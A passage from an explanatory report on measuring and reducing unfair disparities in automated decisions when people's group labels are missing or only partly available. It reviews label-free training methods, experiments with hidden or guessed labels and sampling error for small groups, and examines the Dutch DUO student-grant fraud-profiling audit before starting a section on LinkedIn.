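| Ordinary training | None | 15.6 | 30.3 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
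| ARL | None | 14.6 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 19.3 |
| Reweighting | 0.1% | 10.6 | 25.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 |
| Reweighting | 1% | 6.9 | 20.9 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Reweighting | 100% | 6.6 | 19.9 | 6.8 | 18.7 |

On Adult, ARL narrowed the equalized-odds gap by only one point, less than the 1.3-point margin of uncertainty in the result. Reweighting narrowed it by five points with labels for 0.1% of the training data, or about 20 people. Accuracy hardly changed. On Bank, ARL did slightly better than reweighting did with 0.1% of the labels, but worse than reweighting did with 1%. Oddly, reweighting left smaller gaps on Bank with 1% of the labels than with all of them, perhaps because errors in the guessed labels stop the model from fitting the training data too closely.

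Their own method, BiFair, reweights every training example to shrink the gap among the few people whose group is known, without guessing the missing labels. With group labels for 0.1% of people in the Adult dataset, it reduced the equalized-odds gap to 7.8 points. In another test, the researchers flipped each outcome with probability one half, except for the 0.1% of people with group labels. All the other methods fell to about 50% accuracy because they learned from random outcomes. BiFair remained useful because it could also rely on the few correct outcomes.

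Ozdayi and colleagues conclude that methods without group labels "exhibit relatively high bias". Their results support this for ARL on these measures, but they did not test DRO. ARL was not designed to equalise rates, so the results are a good reason not to use it for that purpose, but they are not evidence that it fails at its intended one.

In their survey, Kenfack and colleagues report that methods aimed at the worst group fail to improve demographic parity, although some improve equalized odds. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in theirs, and add that these methods cannot guarantee fairness for any particular demographic group. They also describe two methods meant to fix known weaknesses. SURE upweights a region only if its error rate is higher than chance would explain, which makes it less likely to upweight random errors. Blind Pareto Fairness protects the worst-off group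 without imposing unnecessary losses on better-served ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly uses tasks with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training images appear against water. Each group is a combination of bird type and background, and an ordinary model does badly on groups such as landbirds over water.

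In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) identifies the atypical pictures without using group labels at any stage. After ordinary training, Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every picture. The model's prediction changes far more often for pictures that break the usual pattern, because it has fitted each of them individually instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with these pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain achieved with true group labels, which gave 85.8%.

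In a table in *SAGE* (2026), the label-free method DISC comes even closer on Waterbirds, with 88.7% compared with 89.9% for Sagawa and colleagues' method with full labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that CFKD, also label-free, raised average accuracy across groups from 51.3% to 79.6% in one version of a task using photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities.

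Training without group labels can now work well, at least when one strong clue misleads the model. A model's errors are seldom tied so cleanly to people's race or sex, and Kenfack and colleagues point out that researchers often test these methods only on benchmarks with such a clue, not on fairness data.

Many methods that appear to need no group labels use them to choose their settings. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, then trains again with extra copies of the examples it got wrong. Its users must choose how long the first round lasts and how many copies to add. They usually try several combinations and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set that has group labels. According to *SAGE*, JTT's worst-group accuracy on hair colour in celebrity photographs was 81.1% with group labels for validation and 40.6% without them. The second figure is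 no better than the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training.

Researchers have become more careful to distinguish methods by when they use group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods that need labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) highlights the best results only among methods that use validation labels. But a few labels may not be enough for validation. The reproducibility study found that choosing between models became unreliable with only two validation examples per minority group.

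### Checking the result without labels

All these studies used known or estimated groups to evaluate their methods, even when they trained and tuned without them. An organisation with no labels cannot repeat that evaluation. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Kenfack and colleagues argue that the reasons labels are missing in training will often apply to testing too. Wang and colleagues add that most benchmarks simulate missing labels by deleting them from complete data, which may not reflect how people withhold them in practice.

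*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes an algorithm that divides people into its own groups, and proves a bound on how much worse the result can be than if the algorithm had used the true groups. The bound is of limited help because it depends on how far the two sets of groups differ, which a user without labels can't measure.

The organisation can check overall accuracy, look at which kinds of people ARL upweights, and calculate the lowest accuracy any group could have. The lender from the first section had 1,000 applicants and was right about 88% of them. If no group is smaller than 200 people, the worst possibility is that all 120 errors fell on one group of 200, so accuracy in every group is at least 40%. Group B's actual accuracy was 80%. DRO also guarantees a limit on each group's loss, and that limit can be similarly loose.

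The same calculation sets no useful limit on the gap in approval rates. The lender approved 560 people and rejected 440, so a group of 200 could have been entirely approved or entirely rejected. Even the guarantee on accuracy requires correct outcomes for everyone, which a real lender doesn't have.

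## Experiments that hide most of the labels: how few are enough

An organisation that can't label everyone may still be able to label some people. To test how few labels are enough, researchers take a dataset that records everyone's group, hide most of the labels, and check how much the results change.

### Labels hidden from training but not from the auditor

The 2026 version of Tomar's experiment on US census survey data imitates an auditor who compares five methods and recommends one to reduce disparity. The four prediction tasks concern income, employment, public health coverage and whether someone has moved to a new home. One method is ordinary training, and another sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalise the odds. The other three change the training data by reweighting it by group and outcome, by blending records from different states and years, or by blending records from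 different racial or sex groups.

Tomar ran the audit 560 times with everyone's labels, then repeated each run with labels for 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 0% of people, chosen at random. In three more settings, people in the largest race-and-sex group kept their labels four times as often as everyone else. The auditor recommended whichever method did best on a given fairness criterion, and Tomar tried four criteria.

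Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with every label present, which changed it in 53.8%. The table gives the share of recommendations that changed at different levels of labelling.

| People with labels | Labels missing at random | Labels missing mostly outside the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% | – |
| 50% | 29.5% | 36.5% |
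| 20% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| 0% | 60.2% | – |

Only the last row exceeds the figure for plain reruns. With no labels, reweighting and blending by group both become ordinary training, so three of the five candidates are the same model and the auditor's rule picks among them alphabetically. Tomar therefore recounts the three as one method, which lowers 60.2% to 43.7%. That recount seems too generous, because it treats a switch from reweighting to ordinary training as no change. With full labels, the reweighted model was a different model, and an organisation without labels can't train it.

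Tomar acknowledges that the comparison with reruns also has a weakness. Each rerun drew a different sample of people, while hiding labels left the sample unchanged. Reruns on the same people would probably have changed the recommendation less often, perhaps less often than missing labels did. Many of the changes also hardly mattered, because the methods were nearly tied. If we count only cases where each audit's recommended method led by at least one percentage point, missing labels changed the recommendation 18.1% of the time.

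The biggest limit of the design is that Tomar hid labels only from training and from the adjustment of decisions. The auditor kept everyone's true label for measuring the gaps and choosing a method, so the result applies to an auditor who can already measure every method accurately. For that auditor, having only some of the training labels seldom makes more difference than chance does. The result does not show that an organisation could manage with labels for 10% of people, because the organisation would have to measure the gaps on the same 10%.

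Tomar's audit ignores any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Even with complete labels, only about 12 of the 18 possible combinations of race and sex met that minimum on average, and the median size of those groups was 161 people. If only one person in ten had a label, a group of 161 would have about 16 labelled members, and the audit would drop it.

### Guessing the rest from a few

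If some people's labels are available, an analyst can train a model on them to guess everyone else's. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, did this with labels for 20% of each dataset. They suspected that doubtful guesses do more harm than good, so they also measured how sure the guesser was about each person. They ran it many times with random parts of the network switched off, averaged the resulting probabilities p for each group, and calculated

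uncertainty = −Σ over groups a of [ p(a) × ln p(a) ]

With two groups, this score is 0 when the guesser gives one group all the probability and 0.69 when it gives each group half. For the census dataset Adult, the experiment used a cut-off of 0.30, equivalent to a probability of about 91% for the likelier group. The prediction model was then trained only on people whose scores fell below the cut-off, with a constraint that pushed it towards treating the guessed groups equally.

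The table gives accuracy and the percentage-point gap in positive predictions between men and women in Adult and between racial groups in COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants.

| Training | Group labels used | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | None | 85.1% | 17.1 | 68.1% | 28.5 |
| Constraint on true groups | Everyone's | 82.9% | 0.5 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
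| Constraint on all guesses | 20%, to train the guesser | 82.9% | 0.9 | 63.4% | 4.9 |
| Constraint on confident guesses | 20%, to train the guesser | 83.0% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 8.5 |

Labels for a fifth of the people were nearly as good as labels for everyone. On Adult, even the plain guesses cut the gap from 17.1 points to 0.9, whereas ARL, which uses no labels, left it at 17.3. Kenfack and colleagues also tried smaller labeled shares of Adult, down to 3%, or about 1,465 people, and found that accuracy fell slightly while the gaps stayed small.

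They report that confident guesses can outperform true labels. On Adult the difference is too small to mean much. On COMPAS the model was more accurate but left a wider gap, which is a different compromise but not clearly a better one. Their explanation is that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group it can't work out. This fits the law-student data, where the guesser was right only 55% of the time and the gap was tiny. It fits COMPAS less well, because COMPAS had the largest gap of their five datasets even though its guesses were far less certain than Adult's.

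If the people left out for uncertain labels are mostly from one group, the constraint also gives that group less protection. Kenfack and colleagues found that minority groups remained reasonably well represented, but recommended checking this. They also assumed that true labels were available for the test data, and acknowledged that this may not hold in practice. Without those labels, they could not have shown that the gap on Adult had fallen below one point.

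### How accurate the guesses must be

Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, simulated errors in inferred group labels instead of inferring the labels themselves. They took the true group labels in COMPAS and in a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, and flipped a growing share of them until every label was wrong. At each of 11 levels of accuracy, they applied six methods of reducing disparity. They scored the results with the true labels, dividing the lower group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates.

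When 75% of the group labels were correct, all six methods gave fairer results than no intervention, and prediction accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Setting separate cut-offs by group was among the methods most affected by wrong labels, because it applies each person's label directly to the decision. The most robust method shifts the input data so that each feature has a similar distribution in both groups. When fewer than half of the labels were correct, several methods made the results less fair because they helped the group that was already ahead.

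The researchers also tested real guessers, which inferred the gender of 736 politicians from their Twitter accounts with roughly 75% accuracy. The task was to predict each politician's party. The fairness ratio was 0.52 with no intervention. The best method raised it to 0.73 using guessed gender and 0.94 using true gender, so the guesses gave about half the improvement that the true labels did.

Wang and Singh recommend using guessed labels only if they are at least 75% accurate. That rule is too simple for two reasons. First, the simulations included mistakes that were more common in one group than the other, but never mistakes linked to the outcome, like those in the North Carolina insurance data, where wrong guesses followed the ZIP code. Second, the simulated groups were fairly large, and 75% accuracy can be too low for a small one. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population, and the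 guesses are correct for 75% of members and 75% of non-members. Among 1,000 people, 15 of the 20 members would be correctly identified, and 245 non-members would be wrongly added. About 94% of the people placed in the group wouldn't belong there.

### The argument for weak guesses

Accurate guesses raise a privacy problem because they can reveal someone's race to an organisation when that person may have chosen not to disclose it. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, therefore argue that organisations should deliberately use inaccurate guessers and correct the statistics afterwards.

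The correction requires the guessers' error rates, which normally means comparing guesses with true labels. Zhu and colleagues instead use three guessers and look at how often they agree. If the guessers make their mistakes independently of one another within each true group, then

P(g₁, g₂, g₃) = Σ over groups a of [ P(a) × P(g₁ | a) × P(g₂ | a) × P(g₃ | a) ]

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the three guesses about one person. The left side comes from counting, and with three guessers there are enough equations to solve for the error rates and the group sizes.

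If two groups are the same size and three guessers are each right 70% of the time, all three give the same answer for 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of people. At 80% accuracy, they would agree on 52%. An analyst who sees 37% agreement can therefore work out that the accuracy is 70%, provided the guessers are equally good and better than chance. If the decision is unrelated to the guessers' mistakes, the measured gap between the groups is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the true gap, so a measured gap of 8 points means a true gap of 20.

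The correction depends on the guessers making independent mistakes. Three guessers that rely on the same surname list will make many of the same mistakes and agree more often, so they will look more accurate than they are and the correction will be too small. Zhu and colleagues suggest a statistical test on the guesses as a rough check of independence, but guessers that work at all will be correlated because they all track the true group. An analyst with only three guessers needs some true labels to find out whether the guesses are independent within each group.

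Their test on COMPAS probably broke this condition, since all three guessers inferred race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. The true gap between racial groups in the predictions was about 20 points. Estimates from the uncorrected guesses were off by 41% to 51% of that gap, depending on the prediction model. The better of two versions of the correction reduced the error to between 11% and 31%, or roughly 2 to 6 points. Uncorrected guesses also made random forests look fairer than decision trees when the opposite was true.

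A second test used photographs of celebrities, one gender guesser and two simulated ones, with random noise added to make the guesses less accurate. When the guesses were 58% accurate, the correction reduced the error from 78% to between 9% and 20%, depending on the version. When they were 82% accurate, one version made the estimate worse. The noise followed the independence condition by design, so these results are closer to a best case.

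Noise protects privacy by limiting how much each guess reveals. If a program flips each guess with probability 0.4, seeing the result changes the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of at most 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. But an organisation with three independent guesses can combine them. If each is right 60% of the time and all three place someone in the group, a 50% chance rises to 77%. The correction depends on the guesses being independent, which also makes them more revealing when combined, so privacy is weaker unless the organisation keeps them apart.

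### Measuring a gap with labels for 1% of people

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) combined a few true labels with guesses for everyone else. Three of the researchers had also worked on the tax study, and they again used guessed probabilities to calculate a low and a high estimate of the gap. The true gap lies between the two estimates if two covariances have the same sign. The 2023 paper extended this method to gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and used a small labelled sample to check the signs.

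They tested it on voter records from six southern US states where voters state their race. A model predicted who would vote in 2016, and the researchers compared its results for Black voters and everyone else. In each state they took 150,000 people and kept the true labels of 1,500, or 1%. Allowing for sampling error, the range between the estimates contained the true gap in every state and on every measure. Bounds that assume nothing about the signs always ran from 50 points in one direction to 50 in the other, and the range between the estimates was on average 3.8 times narrower.

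Labels for one per cent of people were enough because they were needed only to determine whether two quantities were positive or negative. The size of the gap came from the guesses for all 150,000 people, which were quite good, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. Measuring the gap directly from the 1,500 labels would have been much more demanding.

Elzayn and colleagues used the same idea to train a model. For a target gap α, they looked for the most accurate model that satisfied

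high estimate ≤ α, and both covariances ≥ 0

They computed the high estimate from everyone's guessed labels and the covariances from the 1,500 true ones. They also solved the problem with the gap in the other direction and kept the more accurate solution. In Florida, an ordinary model had gaps of 21 to 29 points, depending on the measure. Averaged over ten trials, the new method met the target in all 12 combinations of measure and target. A model trained only on the 1,500 labelled people met it in none, because a constraint that held for so few people did not hold for new ones.

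Simulations in the published version suggest that with few features and a large labelled sample, the analyst can ignore the guesses and train only on people with true labels. With 50 features, that approach missed the target even when 10,000 of the 50,000 people were labelled. But the researchers built the simulated data so that the covariances had the right sign, and they caution that a very small labelled sample might not be enough to enforce the signs. The method compares only two groups at a time, and the researchers leave combinations such as race and sex to future work.

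### Small groups

Black voters are a large minority in those six states. Suppose instead that a group makes up 2% of the 150,000 people. A random 1% sample contains 1,500 people, of whom about 30 belong to the group. The 95% margin of error on a rate p estimated from n people is approximately

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

If 15 of 30 people received a favourable decision, the 95% margin of error is 17.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 32% to 68%. Almost all the uncertainty about the gap comes from these 30 people, and the other 1,470 people in the sample can't reduce it. The sample will usually fail to show a gap smaller than about 18 points.

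| People labelled | Group is 50% of people | Group is 10% | Group is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1,500) | 750 labels, ±3.6 points | 150 labels, ±8.0 points | 30 labels, ±17.9 points |
| 5% (7,500) | 3,750 labels, ±1.6 points | 750 labels, ±3.6 points | 150 labels, ±8.0 points |
| 20% (30,000) | 15,000 labels, ±0.8 points | 3,000 labels, ±1.8 points | 600 labels, ±4.0 points |

To halve the margin of error, an organisation needs four times as many labels. For a margin of 5 percentage points, it needs about 384 labels from the small group, which means asking roughly 19,200 randomly chosen people, or 13% of the total.

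Even these figures are optimistic for some measures. If only half of the group would repay a loan, its true-positive rate is estimated from 15 labels, and the margin grows to 25 points. Rates of rare decisions are even harder to measure. The IRS audits 0.54% of returns, so a sample of 30 taxpayers would probably contain no audits, which is compatible with any audit rate up to about 10%.

Analysts can find more group members with the same number of requests by using guesses about membership to choose whom to ask. If a third of the people with certain surnames and addresses belong to the group, 1,500 requests sent to them could identify 500 members instead of 30. The analyst must also sample enough members with atypical names and addresses, and weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Otherwise the estimate will describe only the members who are easiest to guess.

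### Random samples and volunteers

These calculations assume that the people with labels are a random sample. Kenfack and colleagues and Elzayn and colleagues both drew their samples at random, which was possible because the labels already existed. Most organisations have to ask people for this information, and people can choose whether to answer. Meta, for example, began working with the survey company YouGov to invite users to state their race, and YouTube has asked its creators to volunteer their demographics. Zhu and colleagues point out that labels collected this way suffer from sampling bias.

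Suppose that half of the 150,000 people received a favourable decision. A random sample of 1,500 would estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the organisation instead invites everyone to volunteer a label, and 1.2% of the people with a favourable decision do so, compared with 0.8% of the rest. It still gets 1,500 labels, but 900 of them come from people with a favourable decision, so the estimated rate is 60%. The usual formula still gives a margin of 2.5 points, although the estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points.

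For estimating this rate, the 1,500 volunteers are about as useful as a random sample of just 25 people, which has a typical error of 10 points. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't help. With ten times as many volunteers in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 60%, and the calculated margin of error would be even more misleading.

This kind of bias can leave the gap between groups nearly unchanged if it affects both groups alike. Suppose the true rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B, and people with a favourable decision are one and a half times as likely to answer. The observed rates are then 69% and 50%, so the observed gap is 19 points instead of 20. The gap is distorted more when only one group answers selectively, as with the lender in the first section.

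Random selection loses much of its advantage if many of the selected people refuse, since those who agree are partly volunteers. An organisation with a limited budget may therefore learn more by choosing a few thousand people at random and following up with those who don't reply than by inviting everybody once.

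## Student grants in the Netherlands: a disparity unnoticed for ten years

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, did not record its students' origins, so for more than ten years it had no figures showing that its fraud checks fell mainly on students with a migration background. In 2024 the national statistics office, which held that information, counted DUO's students by origin without revealing any individual student's origin to the agency. The disparity was larger than earlier studies had suggested.

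### A score based on education, age and distance

DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. In higher education, a false address would have gained a student almost €2,000 a year from September 2023, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to investigate. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, put the number of students scored at more than 350,000. They give the formula as

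score = education factor × (points for age and distance to parents + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses, 1.1 for other vocational courses, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. Younger students and those registered near their parents got more points. The adjustment, which added up to 30 points, depended on the student's age in different records and how long ago they had left home. Without it, the formula gives scores like these:

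| Student | Education factor | Points | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, lowest vocational level, 500 m from parents | 1.2 | 100 | 120 | Very high |
| Aged 23, lowest vocational level, 3 km from parents | 1.2 | 55 | 66 | High |
| Aged 23, research university, 3 km from parents | 0.8 | 55 | 44 | Medium |
| Aged 22, research university, 100 km from parents | 0.8 | 15 | 12 | Very low |

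A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. If DUO did not know how far away the parents lived, the score was zero and the risk was "unknown".

*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation that DUO hired, describes how DUO staff then went down a list for each region in order of score and chose whom to investigate. A contractor visited the student's address or questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

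### The evidence before the official figures

In June 2023, three Dutch news organisations published a survey of lawyers who had defended students accused of misusing the grant. Of the 70 lawyers approached, 32 responded. They had handled 376 court cases, and in 367 of them (98%) the student had a migration background. The results were a strong reason to investigate, but they covered only students who went to court and whose lawyers answered the survey. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, said that the suspicion of bias was hard to check because DUO had no records on origin. He stopped the risk-based selection, and DUO switched to checking a random sample.

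Two reports followed on 1 March 2024. The consultancy PwC, working for the ministry, used statistics on migration background by postcode. It found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than their scores warranted. (Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* describes the evidence at this stage as based on surnames and assessments, but Algorithm Audit's account of PwC's study mentions only postcodes.)

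The other report, Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, examined the criteria and called the risk profile "effective" and simple. Yet random checks from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance from the parents' home predicted misuse somewhat, but only at certain distances and only in higher education. Students living close to their parents also faced more checks than their scores implied.

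Dijkgraaf and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination the same day, before anyone had counted the students by origin. The case against DUO therefore did not depend entirely on group labels. But nobody yet knew how large the disparity was or where in the process it arose.

### How the statistics office supplied totals

DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which has data on where people and their parents were born. The office returned tables of totals, such as how many students with a high-risk score had a non-European background. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups smaller than ten. Algorithm Audit requested totals for 1,401 groups across five years of data. These groups included every combination of education, age band and distance band.

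A student had a non-European migration background if they were born outside Europe or, in most cases, if at least one parent was. This is an administrative label that students did not choose themselves. Under this definition, someone whose grandparents were immigrants counts as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands.

Neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit received anyone's individual label, which matters because EU law restricts the processing of data on ethnicity. But the totals still reveal something about individuals. In 2014, for example, 65.8% of students aged 23 or 24 at the lowest vocational level had a non-European background, so someone who knew a student's age and course could make a reasonable guess about that student's background.

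### What the true data added

The main analysis covers all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014, of whom 22.0% had a non-European background and 71.7% were of Dutch origin. Because the figures cover every recipient, they have no sampling error. The table gives the rate of each outcome among students with a non-European background, divided by the rate among students of Dutch origin.

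| Outcome | Students compared | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | All recipients | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selected by staff for a check | All recipients | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selected by staff for a check | High risk (60 or more) | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selected by staff for a check | Low risk (1 to 59) | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Selected by staff for a check | Unknown risk | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Visited, but no misuse found | All recipients | 3.0 | – |

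The 6.2 already includes the effect of the score, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the 2.0. In 2014, staff selected about 3.7% of non-European students and 0.6% of students of Dutch origin. (The audit gives the number selected as 2,810, but that is the number of completed visits. Its counts by risk group add up to 3,180. The share of non-European students is about 63% either way, so the ratio hardly changes.)

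The figure of 1.8 for the low-risk group, which here includes the medium category, compares two low selection rates. Staff selected 640 of the group's 171,810 students, about 6 in every 1,000 non-European students and 3 in every 1,000 others. The 2019 figure of 4.2 is higher, but it is based on only about 60 selected students.

The score had not necessarily become neutral by 2019, despite the 0.9 for that year. By then most new students in higher education could no longer get the grant, so the remaining recipients were mainly in vocational education. Many non-European students also had no score because DUO did not know where their parents lived. Among students with a score, the audit's totals imply that 48% of non-European students were rated high risk in 2019, compared with 34% of everyone else. The same calculation for 2014 gives 37% and 16%.

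The official figures also showed which criteria caused the disparity. In 2014, non-European students made up 63.3% of recipients at the lowest vocational level but only 13.2% at research universities. They were also much more common among students living within a kilometre of their parents than among those living far away. Age reduced the disparity, because non-European students tended to be older and older students got lower scores. Removing age from the formula would probably have widened the gap.

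The largest disparity arose after the computer had scored the students, when staff selected from the high-risk group. Students with a non-European background made up 36.0% of that group but 73.9% of those selected. Staff started with the highest scores, which explains part of the increase. But even in the very-high-risk category, only 43.5% of students had a non-European background, so staff must have been responding to something else as well.

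Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials. The work instructions may have contributed to the disparity, because they excluded student houses from visits and treated living with relatives as a reason to visit. A student lodging with an aunt would then be more likely to get a visit than one in a student house, regardless of the official's views on migrants.

Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, discussed the new figures in the education ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). The distortion appeared even stronger in these figures than in PwC's study, although the two methods are not directly comparable. That would fit the mortgage tests described earlier, where estimates weighted by neighbourhood were also too low.

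### What the totals could not answer

It is impossible to tell from the totals whether non-European students misused the grant more often. DUO recorded misuse by 1,240 of the students it visited from the 2014 group, and 86.3% of those 1,240 had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit attributes this share largely to excessive checking, but its own totals suggest that checking was only part of the reason. Non-European students were about six times as likely as everyone else to be visited, but about 22 times as likely to have misuse recorded against them. DUO recorded misuse after roughly 60% of visits to non-European students and 17% of visits to others.

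The difference in those percentages could come from more actual misuse, better information about whom to visit, or harsher judgements during or after the visits. DUO sometimes relied on what neighbours said, and it lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. Random checks could have measured actual misuse, as they did in the tax study, but the samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small to compare groups.

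Totals also limit an analysis to the breakdowns requested when the tables were ordered. The 2019 tables did not break down risk categories by type of education, so Algorithm Audit could not calculate the disparity in scores for vocational students alone. To test whether the rule on student houses explained the staff's choices, an analyst would need a table that combined housing, origin and selection, or access to individual records.

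### Repayment and the regulator's finding

On 29 October 2024, a Dutch court threw out DUO's evidence against one student because the agency had obtained it through indirect discrimination. Bruins expected other courts to do the same. On 11 November he announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. He expected this to affect about 10,000 students. The reversals would cost €47 million, plus €14 million to administer, and the €61 million total is often described as compensation.

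Bruins acknowledged that students who had deliberately cheated would get their money back too. DUO had no other evidence against them and could no longer gather any.

The Dutch data protection authority published its finding on the same day. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 using criteria based on "experience and common sense". The authority found no objective justification for treating students differently on these grounds and held that the processing breached EU data protection law. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) called for strict regulation of such systems and stressed that they had harmed vocational students as well as racialised groups.

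Missing labels only partly explain why the disparity lasted so long. According to Ministerie van OCW, the ministry and DUO had not acted sufficiently on earlier warnings and had never properly evaluated the selection process. They could presumably have asked the statistics office for totals years earlier. The ministry now plans to test any new selection criteria for correlation with migration background before using them. Testing all of DUO's existing processes this way would be slow, since the outside investigation of this one took about half a year.

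### Searching for the affected group without labels

Many organisations have no statistics office to ask, so Holstege and colleagues tested whether a clustering tool could have found the problem from DUO's own data. The tool looks for groups of similar people whose results differ from other people's, whereas the label-free training methods described earlier change the model. In this test, the result was whether a student received a high-risk score, and the tool grouped students by education, age band and distance band. The test excluded the 34,050 students in 2014 whose risk was unknown, leaving 214,599.

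The method, hierarchical bias-aware clustering, works as follows:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one where the result varies most. For a yes-or-no result with a share p of high-risk students, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), which is largest when half the cluster is high risk.
3. Split that cluster in two with k-modes, which groups people who match on as many characteristics as possible.
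4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has an average result no lower than the original cluster's.
5. Repeat until no cluster is left to try or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

The condition on averages in step 4 is always true, because two parts of a cluster cannot both be below its average, so the minimum size determines when the splitting stops. The researchers tried four minimum sizes and chose the one that gave the most clearly separated clusters.

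They used 80% of the students to form the clusters and the other 20% to test them, because differences in the data used for clustering may be flukes. For each cluster, they compared its share of high-risk students, p₁, with the share among everyone else, p₂, using a chi-squared test:

χ² = (p₁ − p₂)² / [ p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students inside and outside the cluster, and p is the high-risk share of both groups combined. Testing several clusters makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance, so they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

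The tool found three clusters. The last column comes from the official totals, which the tool did not use.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | High risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | Research university students, usually far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Often at universities of applied sciences | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More often vocational students, near their parents, aged 15–18 or 25–50 | 50% | 41% |

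In the test data, 49.5% of cluster 3 was high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. The χ² was about 4,600, far above the 5.7 or so needed for significance at the 5% level after the correction. Some difference was bound to appear, because DUO calculated the score almost entirely from the same three characteristics that the tool used to form the clusters. With so many students, even cluster 2's difference of two percentage points was highly significant.

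The test therefore could not show whether the difference was unfair, or which protected group it affected, if any. Without the official figures, an auditor would have known only that vocational students living near their parents often got high scores, which was predictable from the formula. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that type of education is not a protected attribute under the Dutch equal treatment act. The auditor might have suspected age discrimination instead, since cluster 3 had unusually many of the youngest and oldest students.

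To interpret the cluster, Holstege and colleagues took the official share of non-European students for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance, and averaged those shares within each cluster, weighted by the number of students. They call the results estimates, but the figures should be close to exact apart from rounding, because every combination falls entirely within one cluster.

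Most students in cluster 3 did not have a non-European background, and the cluster included only about a third of the non-European students with a risk score. An organisation that had compensated or protected only that cluster would have missed the other non-European students.

The flagged group also depends on the settings. When Algorithm Audit ran an earlier version of the tool on the 2014 data with a minimum of 25,000 students per cluster, the worst cluster contained 27,196 students, all on the higher vocational courses. It therefore left out the lowest vocational level, where non-European students were most common. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. They applied it only to the risk score, whose three inputs do not include student houses or relatives at the same address. Those factors may have influenced the staff's choices,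 which were far more unequal.

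## LinkedIn: volunteered labels for 6% of members, combined with guesses under encryption

DUO's auditors could ask a national statistics office for totals by origin, but LinkedIn had only a voluntary survey, in which about 6% of its US members had stated their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the company combines those answers with BISG guesses for everyone else. LinkedIn encrypts the data so that no team sees a member's race probabilities and results together. All but one of the researchers work at LinkedIn, and the other did the work while employed there.

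### Why the volunteers were not enough

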